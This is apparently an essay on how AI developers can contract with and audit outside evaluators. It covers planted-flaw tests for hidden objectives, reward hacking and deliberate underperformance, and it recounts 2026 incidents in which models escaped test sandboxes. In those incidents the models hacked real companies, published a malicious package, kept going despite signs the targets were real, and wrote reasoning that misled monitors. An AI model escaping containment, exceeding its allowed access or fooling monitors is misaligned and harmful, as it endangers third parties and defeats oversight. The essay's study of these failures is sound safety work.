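The second clause requires the evaluator to tell a client about a serious defect in any infrastructure the client's runs used, even if the evaluator found the defect while testing someone else's model. Ordinary contracts often require notice only if something happens to the client's own data or passwords. The new duty can be limited to defects in a configuration, harness or shared service that the client's runs used. If the evaluator can't tell whether the client's runs used the defective component, it should have to say so. Otherwise, poor records would excuse it from giving notice.

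This kind of notice already happens voluntarily. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, reports that Meta learned of its own case from Irregular.

The third clause, retrospective mapping, entitles the client to have the evaluator check past runs for a faulty configuration and report which ones it affected. This is hard to do without preparation, because logs expire and the people who run the tests may not know which version of the harness they used. The clause's main value may be that it forces the evaluator to keep good records from the start.

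### A defect found three months later

Norwick tests Larkfield's model in March, and the model succeeds in 21 of 60 runs, or 35%. That exceeds Larkfield's 30% limit, so Larkfield restricts the model's cyber abilities. In June, while testing another company's model, Norwick discovers that version 4.2 of its harness let models reach the internet through the package server.

Without the three clauses, Norwick doesn't have to tell Larkfield about the defect, because nobody exposed Larkfield's data. In August, Larkfield reads about the defect and asks whether it affected the March test. Norwick deleted its logs after 60 days and never recorded which runs used version 4.2, so it can only say that some of them might have. Larkfield has to choose between repeating all 60 runs and keeping a restriction it may not need. Larkfield also can't find out whether its model attacked a real company's computers.

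With these clauses in the contract, Norwick notifies Larkfield within two days of finding the defect and identifies 15 affected runs. The model succeeded in 12 of those runs (80%), compared with 9 of the other 45 (20%). The network logs show that the model connected to an outside company's server in two runs, so Norwick and Larkfield can warn that company.

Larkfield shouldn't lift the restriction yet. Nine successes in 45 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 34%, and the 15 affected runs may have used easier tasks. But Larkfield now needs to repeat only those 15 runs on a repaired harness.

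The clauses help only after somebody finds the defect, and Norwick could still keep inaccurate records. There is no evidence yet on how well the clauses work, since they come from an opinion piece rather than a trial. But they cost little compared with repeating a whole evaluation, and a small developer like Larkfield may have no other way to get a direct answer.

### Publishing the results and correcting errors

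A developer that finds mistakes in an evaluator's work needs a way to correct them that doesn't let it block embarrassing findings. The process behind METR's Frontier Risk Report (2026) is a useful model. METR gave each company a private report and let the company approve which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but the companies "had no editorial control".

A developer that controls what evidence is published can still weaken a report, because a harsh conclusion looks unfair if readers can't see what supports it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, has described what OpenAI's review removed from METR's GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He says the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't verify that, but they know what kind of material is missing. A contract should let the evaluator describe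 what the developer removed and say whether the cuts affected its conclusions or tone.

Larkfield might give itself 15 working days to review a draft, with silence counting as consent. It could ask Norwick to remove only material on an agreed list, such as trade secrets, personal information and working attack instructions. If the report describes a jailbreak that still works, Larkfield could delay publication for up to 60 days while it fixes the problem.

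The contract also needs to define "factual error". It is a factual error if the report says the model had 50 attempts at each task when the records show 20, but only a disagreement if Larkfield thinks the report exaggerates the danger. In either case, Larkfield sends its evidence in writing and Norwick decides whether to change the text. If they still disagree, Norwick publishes Larkfield's objection next to the finding. If Larkfield can't reproduce a jailbreak, it can likewise say so in the report but can't require Norwick to remove the jailbreak.

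Norwick shouldn't be able to veto disclosure either. If Larkfield's checks show that a clean report came from a weak search, Larkfield should be free to tell regulators and Norwick's other clients, as long as it doesn't reveal the test items.

The evaluator should also state in its report what it couldn't check. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes this point about evaluators who work inside AI companies, but it applies equally to ordinary tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers who know that can give a clean result less weight.

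Finally, the contract should say which of the developer's employees may talk to the evaluator, and about what. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had violated its policies on sensitive information. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may miss a problem they could have pointed out.

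## Testing the evaluator with cases whose answer is known

A good contract helps a developer find out how an evaluator did its work, but not how many flaws the evaluator missed. The developer can learn part of this by planting some flaws and seeing whether the evaluator finds them. This is a known-answer test, like NIST's tests of face recognition software, except that the developer has to make its own cases.

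### Preparing, hiding and scoring the cases

Suppose Norwick also red-teams safeguards, and Larkfield wants to know how good it is at this. Larkfield makes several versions of its safeguards, plants a flaw in some of them, and asks Norwick to attack them all. Four of the versions might look like this:

| Version (invented example) | What Larkfield did | What Norwick should report |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Switched off the filter for requests in Welsh | Harmful answers to requests in Welsh |
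| Lapwing | Nothing | No serious flaw |
| Plover | Set the monitor to read only the first 4,000 words of a conversation | Harmful answers late in long conversations |
| Curlew | Brought back a jailbreak that it fixed last year and never published | That jailbreak |

Larkfield's staff should check that every planted flaw works before they hand anything over. Otherwise they might blame Norwick for missing a flaw that isn't there. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a similar problem in a commercial test for firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them. Someone bought two copies of the kit for their laboratory. The same guns had fired the bullets in both, but only one kit's bullets had marks clear enough to support a definite answer.

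Lapwing is a clean control, a version without a planted flaw. It may still have a real flaw that nobody at Larkfield knows about, so if Norwick reports one, somebody has to try to reproduce it before calling it a false alarm. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, had this problem when it tested its own analysts with disguised samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst also reported methamphetamine, which was in the sample because the staff who prepared it had contaminated it.

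Norwick should receive these versions the way it receives ordinary work, from the same contact and with the same kind of name. The contact shouldn't know which versions have planted flaws, because they might accidentally reveal it. Norwick should also have the same access as in a real evaluation. If it normally works through an API, a test that lets it read the filter's code would measure its skill at a different task.

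Before the reports arrive, Larkfield should write down what counts as finding a flaw. If Norwick writes only that Plover's monitoring may deserve further study, Larkfield should probably count that as a miss, because nobody could fix the flaw from that description. The staff who try to reproduce Norwick's findings shouldn't know which versions have planted flaws, since people tend to confirm what they expect. In a European study of firearms casework cited by Scurich and Albright, the odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion.

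After scoring, Larkfield shares the answers so that Norwick can work out why it missed some of the flaws. Those cases can't be used to test Norwick again, because it now knows what the flaws are. Larkfield also has to make sure that no planted flaw reaches the public, and the safest way is to plant flaws only in copies of the system that it doesn't intend to release.

Larkfield can adapt the method to other kinds of evaluator. It could train a model to fail tasks it can do, and see whether a capabilities evaluator notices. To test an evaluator that reviews risk reports, it could provide a draft with a deliberate mistake.

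### How many planted flaws are enough

If Norwick finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but with so few flaws, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88% (a 95% interval). This uncertainty affects how much a clean report on Larkfield's real safeguards should reassure Larkfield. Suppose Larkfield thought there was a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and Norwick never raises false alarms. A clean report would lower that chance to about 23% if Norwick's true sensitivity is 70%, 35% if it is 46%, and 11% if it is 88%.

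Larkfield may instead want to show, with 95% confidence, that Norwick's sensitivity is above some minimum. It would need this many planted flaws:

| Minimum sensitivity | Flaws needed if Norwick finds them all | Flaws needed if Norwick misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The 29 comes from multiplying 0.9 by itself. An evaluator that finds 90% of flaws has an 81% chance of finding two in a row, but only about a 4.7% chance of finding 29 in a row. If Norwick finds all 29, its sensitivity is probably above 90%. But the test is hard to pass, since even an evaluator that finds 95% of flaws has about a 77% chance of missing at least one of the 29.

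Few developers could make 29 good planted flaws for one evaluator, but a smaller test can still expose a bad evaluator. If Norwick finds only one of five planted flaws, Larkfield can be confident that Norwick's sensitivity is well below 90%, because an evaluator with 90% sensitivity would find one or none in less than one in 2,000 such tests.

These figures assume that the flaws are independent examples of the kind Larkfield cares about. If Larkfield switches off its filter in Welsh, Basque and 18 other languages, it has in effect planted one flaw 20 times. Asking Norwick to attack Heron 20 times wouldn't help either, because that would show how reliably Norwick finds one flaw, but not how many others it can find.

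### Why false alarms need clean controls

An evaluator that reported every possible flaw in every version would find all the planted ones. Larkfield could tell that such reports were worthless only by including versions with no planted flaws.

Suppose two red teams each find 14 of 20 planted flaws. One reports a flaw that doesn't exist in 1 of 20 clean versions, and the other does so in 12 of 20. The second team is nearly as likely to report a flaw when there isn't one as when there is. If f is the share of clean versions that get a false alarm, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report becomes

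p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If the chance starts at 50%, a clean report from the first team lowers it to 24%, but one from the second team lowers it only to about 43%.

A test without clean controls can also cause false alarms. In 2023, about 280 firearms examiners took a commercial test in which they compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One comparison was easy, but on the other three, examiners wrongly reported a match 19% of the time. Scurich and Albright quote an inquiry by the examiners' professional association, which found that some examiners had assumed there must be a match. An evaluator that knows every version has a planted flaw may likewise keep looking until it finds something that resembles one.

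*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of the 317 blind cases Houston's crime laboratory submitted up to July 2018 were negative samples, which served as clean controls. A developer will usually have far fewer clean controls, and a perfect record on a few is weak evidence. If an evaluator raises no false alarms on ten clean versions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

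The developer's staff can check whether a reported jailbreak works by running it. Claims that a model has a hidden goal or deliberately does badly on tests are much harder to confirm, so false alarms matter more for these claims.

### AI models with planted behaviours

The closest evidence from AI comes from experiments in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask someone else to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, known as reward hacking, and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access to the model looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

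This shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective. It is poor evidence of how often they would find one, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same flaw.

Limited access can keep even a good team from finding flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second experiment, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which teams that could see only a model's inputs and outputs could not reliably identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Evaluators who work through an API often have only that level of access. If an evaluator with such limited access misses a planted flaw, the developer may need to give the evaluator more access rather than replace it.

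AuditBench is a much larger set of cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, where several of the paper's authors work. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which produced four models for each behaviour. They checked that all 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

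The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool used a second model to write many different texts for the target model to continue, and with it the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

Success depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With that tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. A developer that planted all its flaws in the way that is easiest to detect could therefore greatly overrate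 its evaluator.

The agent's success rate also varied greatly by behaviour. With ordinary chat, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Its average score would have been very different if the researchers had chosen more behaviours like one or the other.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, a gap that developers shouldn't copy in their own tests. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. One tool, which altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest, often led models to report misbehaviour they didn't have. The agent then wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Testing models without a planted behaviour would have shown how often the agent ended up accusing a model of something it doesn't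 do.

The researchers released the models and their training data, so a developer can test an evaluator on these models without making its own. But the evaluator may already have practised on them.

These experiments tested research teams and an automated agent, rather than firms paid by a developer. It is unclear whether any developer has given a commercial evaluator a known-answer test. A developer that had done so might well keep the results private.

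### Disguised cases in a crime laboratory

Houston's laboratory has tested paid professionals this way during their ordinary work since 2015. Its quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent the cases. For a drink-driving case, they make up a suspect's name and driving licence number, choose a street address in the city, and get a case number from the police records system. They put vials of blood with a known alcohol content into the same kit police officers use. Several officers let the laboratory submit requests in their names. By 2018, the laboratory aimed to make these cases about 5% of each section's work.

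By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of the cases and recognized 51 of them, or about 6%, as tests. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing more messily or with their other hand. A fingerprint analyst saw that the prints on a crowbar were where nobody would normally hold it. A firearms examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it smelled familiar, although she had never examined it before.

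Drug analysts recognized 31 of 284 test cases as tests, partly because the drugs the laboratory had bought from suppliers didn't look like street drugs. The laboratory solved this by using drugs the police were about to destroy.

Hundl and colleagues rated all 901 results as satisfactory, but the tests revealed mistakes in how the laboratory handled cases. An analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and the laboratory rewrote the procedure. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. A known-answer test of an AI evaluator could reveal similar mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of a model or leaving a red-teamer's finding out of the final report.

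The laboratory's perfect record also depends on what it counted as an error. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases in which examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases to the wrong gun and never wrongly ruled out a match. But in 106 of 143 comparisons between items from different guns, the examiners said the result was inconclusive, which the laboratory accepts as a satisfactory answer. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so that answer was often reasonable. If only firm correct answers had counted, the examiners would have scored 26% on those 143 comparisons. A red team could get a similarly flattering record if a developer accepted vague warnings as correct answers.

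### How announced tests differ

If a developer tells the evaluator that it is being tested, the results may not reflect its ordinary work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a Centers for Disease Control study that tested clinical laboratories both openly and with samples disguised as real ones. Most laboratories had perfect scores when they knew about the test, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised samples. For the announced tests, laboratories had used only their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis many times, or sent the samples to another laboratory.

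An AI evaluator could easily do the same by assigning an announced test to its best red-teamer and ordinary work to a subcontractor. The announced test would still show what the evaluator can do when it tries hard. If the evaluator does badly even then, the developer has little reason to run a disguised test.

Companies that sell announced tests may also have a reason to make them easy. Scurich and Albright report that the president of the company behind the 2023 bullet test acknowledged commercial pressure to do so. Examiners' error rates on the company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less.

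People may also become more cautious when they recognise a test. In Houston, three of eleven firearms examiners recognised some of the mock bullet cases, and three of eleven recognised some of the mock cartridge cases. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of these results, which claimed that examiners were 43.5% more likely to say "inconclusive" when they realised a case was a test. One forensic scientist says the analysis left out important context from testimony it quoted, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. The head of the Houston laboratory, who collaborated on the paper, warns that the small number of examiners limits what anyone can conclude. The finding is plausible, but a developer shouldn't rely on the exact figure.

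### Objections to planting flaws

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one, or too unusual to represent it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training like theirs changes only a small part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to detect than one that arises from changes spread more widely through the model. The best remedy is probably to bring back real flaws that the developer found and fixed privately, as Larkfield did with Curlew, much as Houston switched to real street drugs. The developer also needs flaws of varying difficulty. In the 2023 bullet test, 98% of examiners got the easy comparison right, so that comparison did little to separate good examiners from bad ones.

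An evaluator may find every old jailbreak and still miss a kind of attack that nobody at the developer has imagined. Its measured sensitivity applies only to flaws like those the developer planted, and the developer should say so whenever it uses the figure. Comparing what two red teams find in the real system can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed, though this method also relies on assumptions.

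The evaluator may also recognise a planted case. In a Dutch police study, firearms examiners spotted 3 of 21 disguised cases mixed in with 779 real ones, because each of those three requests contained cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre. Houston gives analysts a Starbucks gift card when they correctly identify a mock case and charges them a dollar when they wrongly accuse a real one. It also asks how they knew and uses the answers to improve later mock cases. Larkfield could ask Norwick to record which cases it suspects are planted before it sees the answers, then separately score the planted cases Norwick recognised.

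But some evaluators will recognise a case and not say so. *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)*, a proposal for checking cannabis laboratories, notes that it can be hard to tell when a disguise has failed. The reward may make this problem worse, since Houston found that it made analysts very alert to possible tests. Larkfield should therefore treat a high score with some caution even if Norwick reports no suspicions. A low score is more trustworthy, because an evaluator that recognised the test would have had good reason to do well.

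Planted cases also take up the time of scarce experts who could be looking for real flaws. The developer should pay its normal fee for these cases, but the experts still lose the time. The developer's own staff have a lot of work to do too. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time people, which would be a lot for a company of Larkfield's size.

Houston could keep the burden on analysts low because it handles so many cases. If Norwick tested 20 systems a year for Larkfield and 5% had planted flaws, Larkfield would get one result a year and need 29 years to get 29. Larkfield would do better to give Norwick a batch of perhaps ten cases before relying on it for a release, then add one or two a year. Several developers could also share a set of cases, as long as they trusted each other to keep the answers secret. Testing an automated red-teaming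 tool is much easier because the tool can repeat a test with little extra work. The AuditBench study needed more than 11,000 investigations (16 for each model with each of 13 sets of tools), too many for human teams to run.

Secret tests can also damage trust, especially if an evaluator discovers one by accident. The main US federal organisation for forensic standards recommends telling analysts that they will receive disguised tests, without saying which cases are tests. Larkfield could give Norwick this notice in its contract, which could also cap the share of Norwick's work that may be planted and state what Larkfield may do with the scores. The notice may also improve Norwick's ordinary work, since Norwick won't know which cases are tests. Gujarat's pollution auditors similarly knew about the back-checks but not when they would happen.

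An evaluator could reasonably worry that the developer will use the test against it. A developer that dislikes a critical report could plant ten flaws that are almost impossible to find and announce that the evaluator had missed them all. To prevent this, both sides can agree on the range of difficulty before the test begins, and the developer can give the answers to a third party. The developer must also reveal the planted flaws before the evaluator publishes anything or warns a regulator, and the evaluator must treat every flaw as real until then.

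A firm that wants the developer's business is the most likely to accept these terms. A government institute or a donor-funded evaluator may decide it has better uses for its time, and a developer that isn't paying for the work has little power to insist.

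## Checking the test environment and the runs: the Irregular incidents of 2026

An evaluator could find every planted flaw and still leave its test machines connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular made this mistake in 2026, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its tests. A developer can check for this without seeing any test items, by trying to connect to the internet from the test machines.

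### How the incidents came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face. No outside evaluator caused the escape. Anthropic then searched its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude, its model, could have obtained internet access. Across six of those runs, all in Irregular's environments, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

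| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system, which Anthropic learns only in August |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic later finds in its first search |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its search, stops all its cyber evaluations and identifies three incidents |
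| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations, one of which it can't reach |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| Early August | Meta confirms its own case |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| By 19 September | Google confirms the May incidents |

Most of these dates come from the companies' own statements. Martin (2026) reported Meta's confirmation in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, and Constantin (2026) reported Google's in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

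Anthropic's models attacked real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name, and took credentials and user data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. OpenAI also describes its model attacking a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

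Anthropic and OpenAI had both told their models that they had no internet access. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-in, so a developer can't count on victims to report one.

Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts. Its staff discovered them in August while collecting material for METR, and one of them contained the January incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

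METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

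METR also searched its own evaluations and said on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

### One issue or several scenarios

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one issue in a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that no real company or website uses a scenario's fictional names, but this time it missed a little-known domain that did. In a few runs, models from different developers attacked the real site. Irregular says the affected domain lacked common security practices, and that the attacks show nothing notable about any particular model.

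Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and that the January incident came from another challenge in the same environment. The malicious package, for example, had nothing to do with a company's name. If "issue" means the open internet connection, both companies can be right that there was only one. But a single scenario can't explain all four of Anthropic's incidents. A buyer needs to know which explanation is right, because renaming the fictional company would not fix other scenarios that could still reach the internet. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and there are no active issues.

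Irregular has also been slow to say who was affected. On 7 August, Martin asked whether any other clients had the same problem, and a spokesperson declined to go into details. Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably already knew about Google when Martin asked. Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' disclosures. That is a reasonable courtesy, but it left outsiders unable to tell how widespread the problem was.

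Martin also questions Irregular's claim that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", because Anthropic described Mythos 5 as going to "extensive lengths" to publish its package. Both descriptions seem fair, since the individual techniques were basic but the model took well over a thousand actions to get the package published.

Anthropic's explanation changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it thought the models had also interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that possibility but continued about as often. It gave up its plan only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Anthropic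 Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later backed away from that explanation.

Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated. After an incident like this, a developer therefore has to fix both the evaluator's network and its own model.

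### Four developers, one supplier

Constantin argues that the incidents show a problem with managing suppliers, because they came from one badly configured environment. If four companies had each lost control of a model, he argues, the incidents would tell us about what models can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also calls it a problem in the evaluation supply chain. This seems right about how the models got out, but less so about what they did next.

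When developers share an evaluator, faults are rarer, but each one affects all of them. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious network fault in a given year. If four developers use four different evaluators, and the faults are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one developer has a problem and about a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four do. If they all use the same evaluator, both chances are 5%. A single fault could then leave regulators with doubts about every major developer's cyber results at once.

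A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, whereas four separate evaluators would have had no obvious reason to contact each other's clients. But someone has to find the fault first, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. With a shared supplier, each client may assume that another has checked.

### The checks that failed

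In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models.

The companies also didn't test the network carefully enough before the runs. Anthropic says that validating every route to the internet would have helped, which is harder than trying to open a website from the machine where the model starts. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action, using credentials it had found during the exercise. A tester who tried only the starting machine might have concluded that the environment had no internet access. Larkfield should therefore ask Norwick to test the connection from every machine the model could reach, using every credential in the exercise.

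Most runs had no live monitoring. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so that schedule may leave little time to read transcripts before the results are due. A review after the run also can't prevent an attack during it.

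Anthropic and Irregular also had no adequate shared record of the setup. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies for the open connection, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each challenge's setup and assumptions. Irregular considers controlled internet access critical for some realistic tests, so two teams could easily make different assumptions about the same environment. Both companies could catch such a disagreement by checking the run record after a trial run.

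Some of the faults were on Anthropic's side. In January, Claude accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's evaluation harness prevented it from doing so. Claude tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. A developer should check that its own stop command works, as well as checking the evaluator's firewall.

### What reading a sample of transcripts would have caught

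If a developer reads a randomly chosen share q of its transcripts, the chance that it includes at least one of k affected runs is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006. Four were from the Opus 4.7 incident, and the other two incidents had one run each.

| Share of transcripts read | Number read | Chance of including at least one affected run | Chance of including all three incidents |
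|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 56,402 | 95% | 14% |

A 1% review would have taken a lot of work and almost certainly found nothing. The 40% review would have taken one person about five years at ten minutes per transcript, and even then it would probably have missed one of the incidents.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise an attack on a real company whenever they see one. If they recognised it only half the time, the 40% review would have had a 74% chance of catching at least one. Such attacks would have been hard to recognise because the models were supposed to be attacking targets. The attack could also come late in a run. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, so a reviewer who read only the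 first half of the transcript would have seen an ordinary exercise.

The January run wasn't among the 141,006, so a reviewer who read all of them would still have missed it. The developer needs a complete list of runs before choosing a sample, and should compare the evaluator's list with its own record of calls to the model.

### Connection tests and sampling by scenario

A connection test is much more likely to find the fault because it checks the environment itself. Every run in an open environment has a route to the internet, even if only one in thousands leads to an attack.

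Suppose that 141,000 runs come from 300 scenarios, with 470 runs of each. Testing the network once per scenario takes 300 tests, each of which can find the fault before any model runs. Reading 3,000 transcripts, whether ten from each scenario or a random sample of all the runs, has only about a 12% chance of including any of the six attacks.

Sampling by scenario is more useful when reviewers look for any outside connection, including harmless ones. If 20% of runs in an open environment contact a public address, perhaps to download a tool, a sample of ten transcripts has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling by scenario also ensures that somebody looks at rare scenarios. A random 2% sample has about a two-thirds chance of missing a scenario with only 20 runs entirely, and that scenario may have the worst configuration.

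A connection test can go out of date as soon as somebody changes a firewall rule. A scenario can also change without being edited if a stranger registers a domain that matches a fictional company's name, so Irregular now says that evaluators should recheck names before each run. A tester may also miss a route that a capable model would find. OpenAI's models, for example, found a previously unknown software flaw and escaped through it.

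Larkfield could reasonably ask Norwick to test every scenario's network before the first run and after each change. Norwick could then search the network logs of all runs for outside addresses, which takes only a simple program. Larkfield's engineer would still read a few complete transcripts from each scenario, since a network log won't show that a model spent ten hours on a task it couldn't finish.

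### Monitoring every run

Automated monitors can scan every transcript, but they do not reliably distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Irregular says existing monitors flag most of a model's legitimate offensive actions. If a monitor had raised a false alarm on 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, people would have had to sort through about 1,400 false alarms to find six real alarms.

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts from its first three incidents. The classifiers that block hacking in its released models would have stopped all three, but they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet. An evaluator that used them could hardly run a cyber test.

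Another monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the research model's transcript. The monitor caught that incident mainly because the model had written that its target was real, and it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and results. A developer should therefore run this kind of monitor twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without.

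Anthropic has since built a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape or probe a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. This is encouraging, but the incidents are an easy test because Anthropic built the monitor in response to them.

When a test environment is meant to be sealed, monitoring its network traffic is a simpler check. Only calls to the model should leave the environment, so the monitor can flag any other outbound connection without judging whether an attack is legitimate.

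### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says it also follows these practices internally.

| Practice | Which failure it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: no internet by default, with a connection only to the model's API and the access keys kept outside; someone verifies this before each evaluation | The open connection in all four of Anthropic's incidents | A model finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox |
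| Validation: the tested model examines the sandbox and tries to escape, under close supervision | Hidden routes, such as the credentials that Mythos 5 found | A route that the model finds only in a later run |
| Solvable tasks: the evaluator confirms beforehand that the challenge can be completed | Runs in which the model can't reach its target and looks elsewhere | The target breaks during the run, as in January |
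| Explicit scope: each prompt lists permitted targets, actions and network limits | Attacks on a real company that the model takes to be part of the exercise | The model ignores the limits |
| Live monitoring: a monitor that knows the scope alerts a person and ends the run | Attacks that last for hours | The monitor accepts the model's excuses |

Isolation should come first, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Validation is a good way to check the isolation, but it is risky because the evaluator asks a capable model to break out. Anthropic wants evaluators to run this test without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox.

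Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no internet. A model that has only been told there is no internet, when there is, may treat a real website as part of the simulation. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

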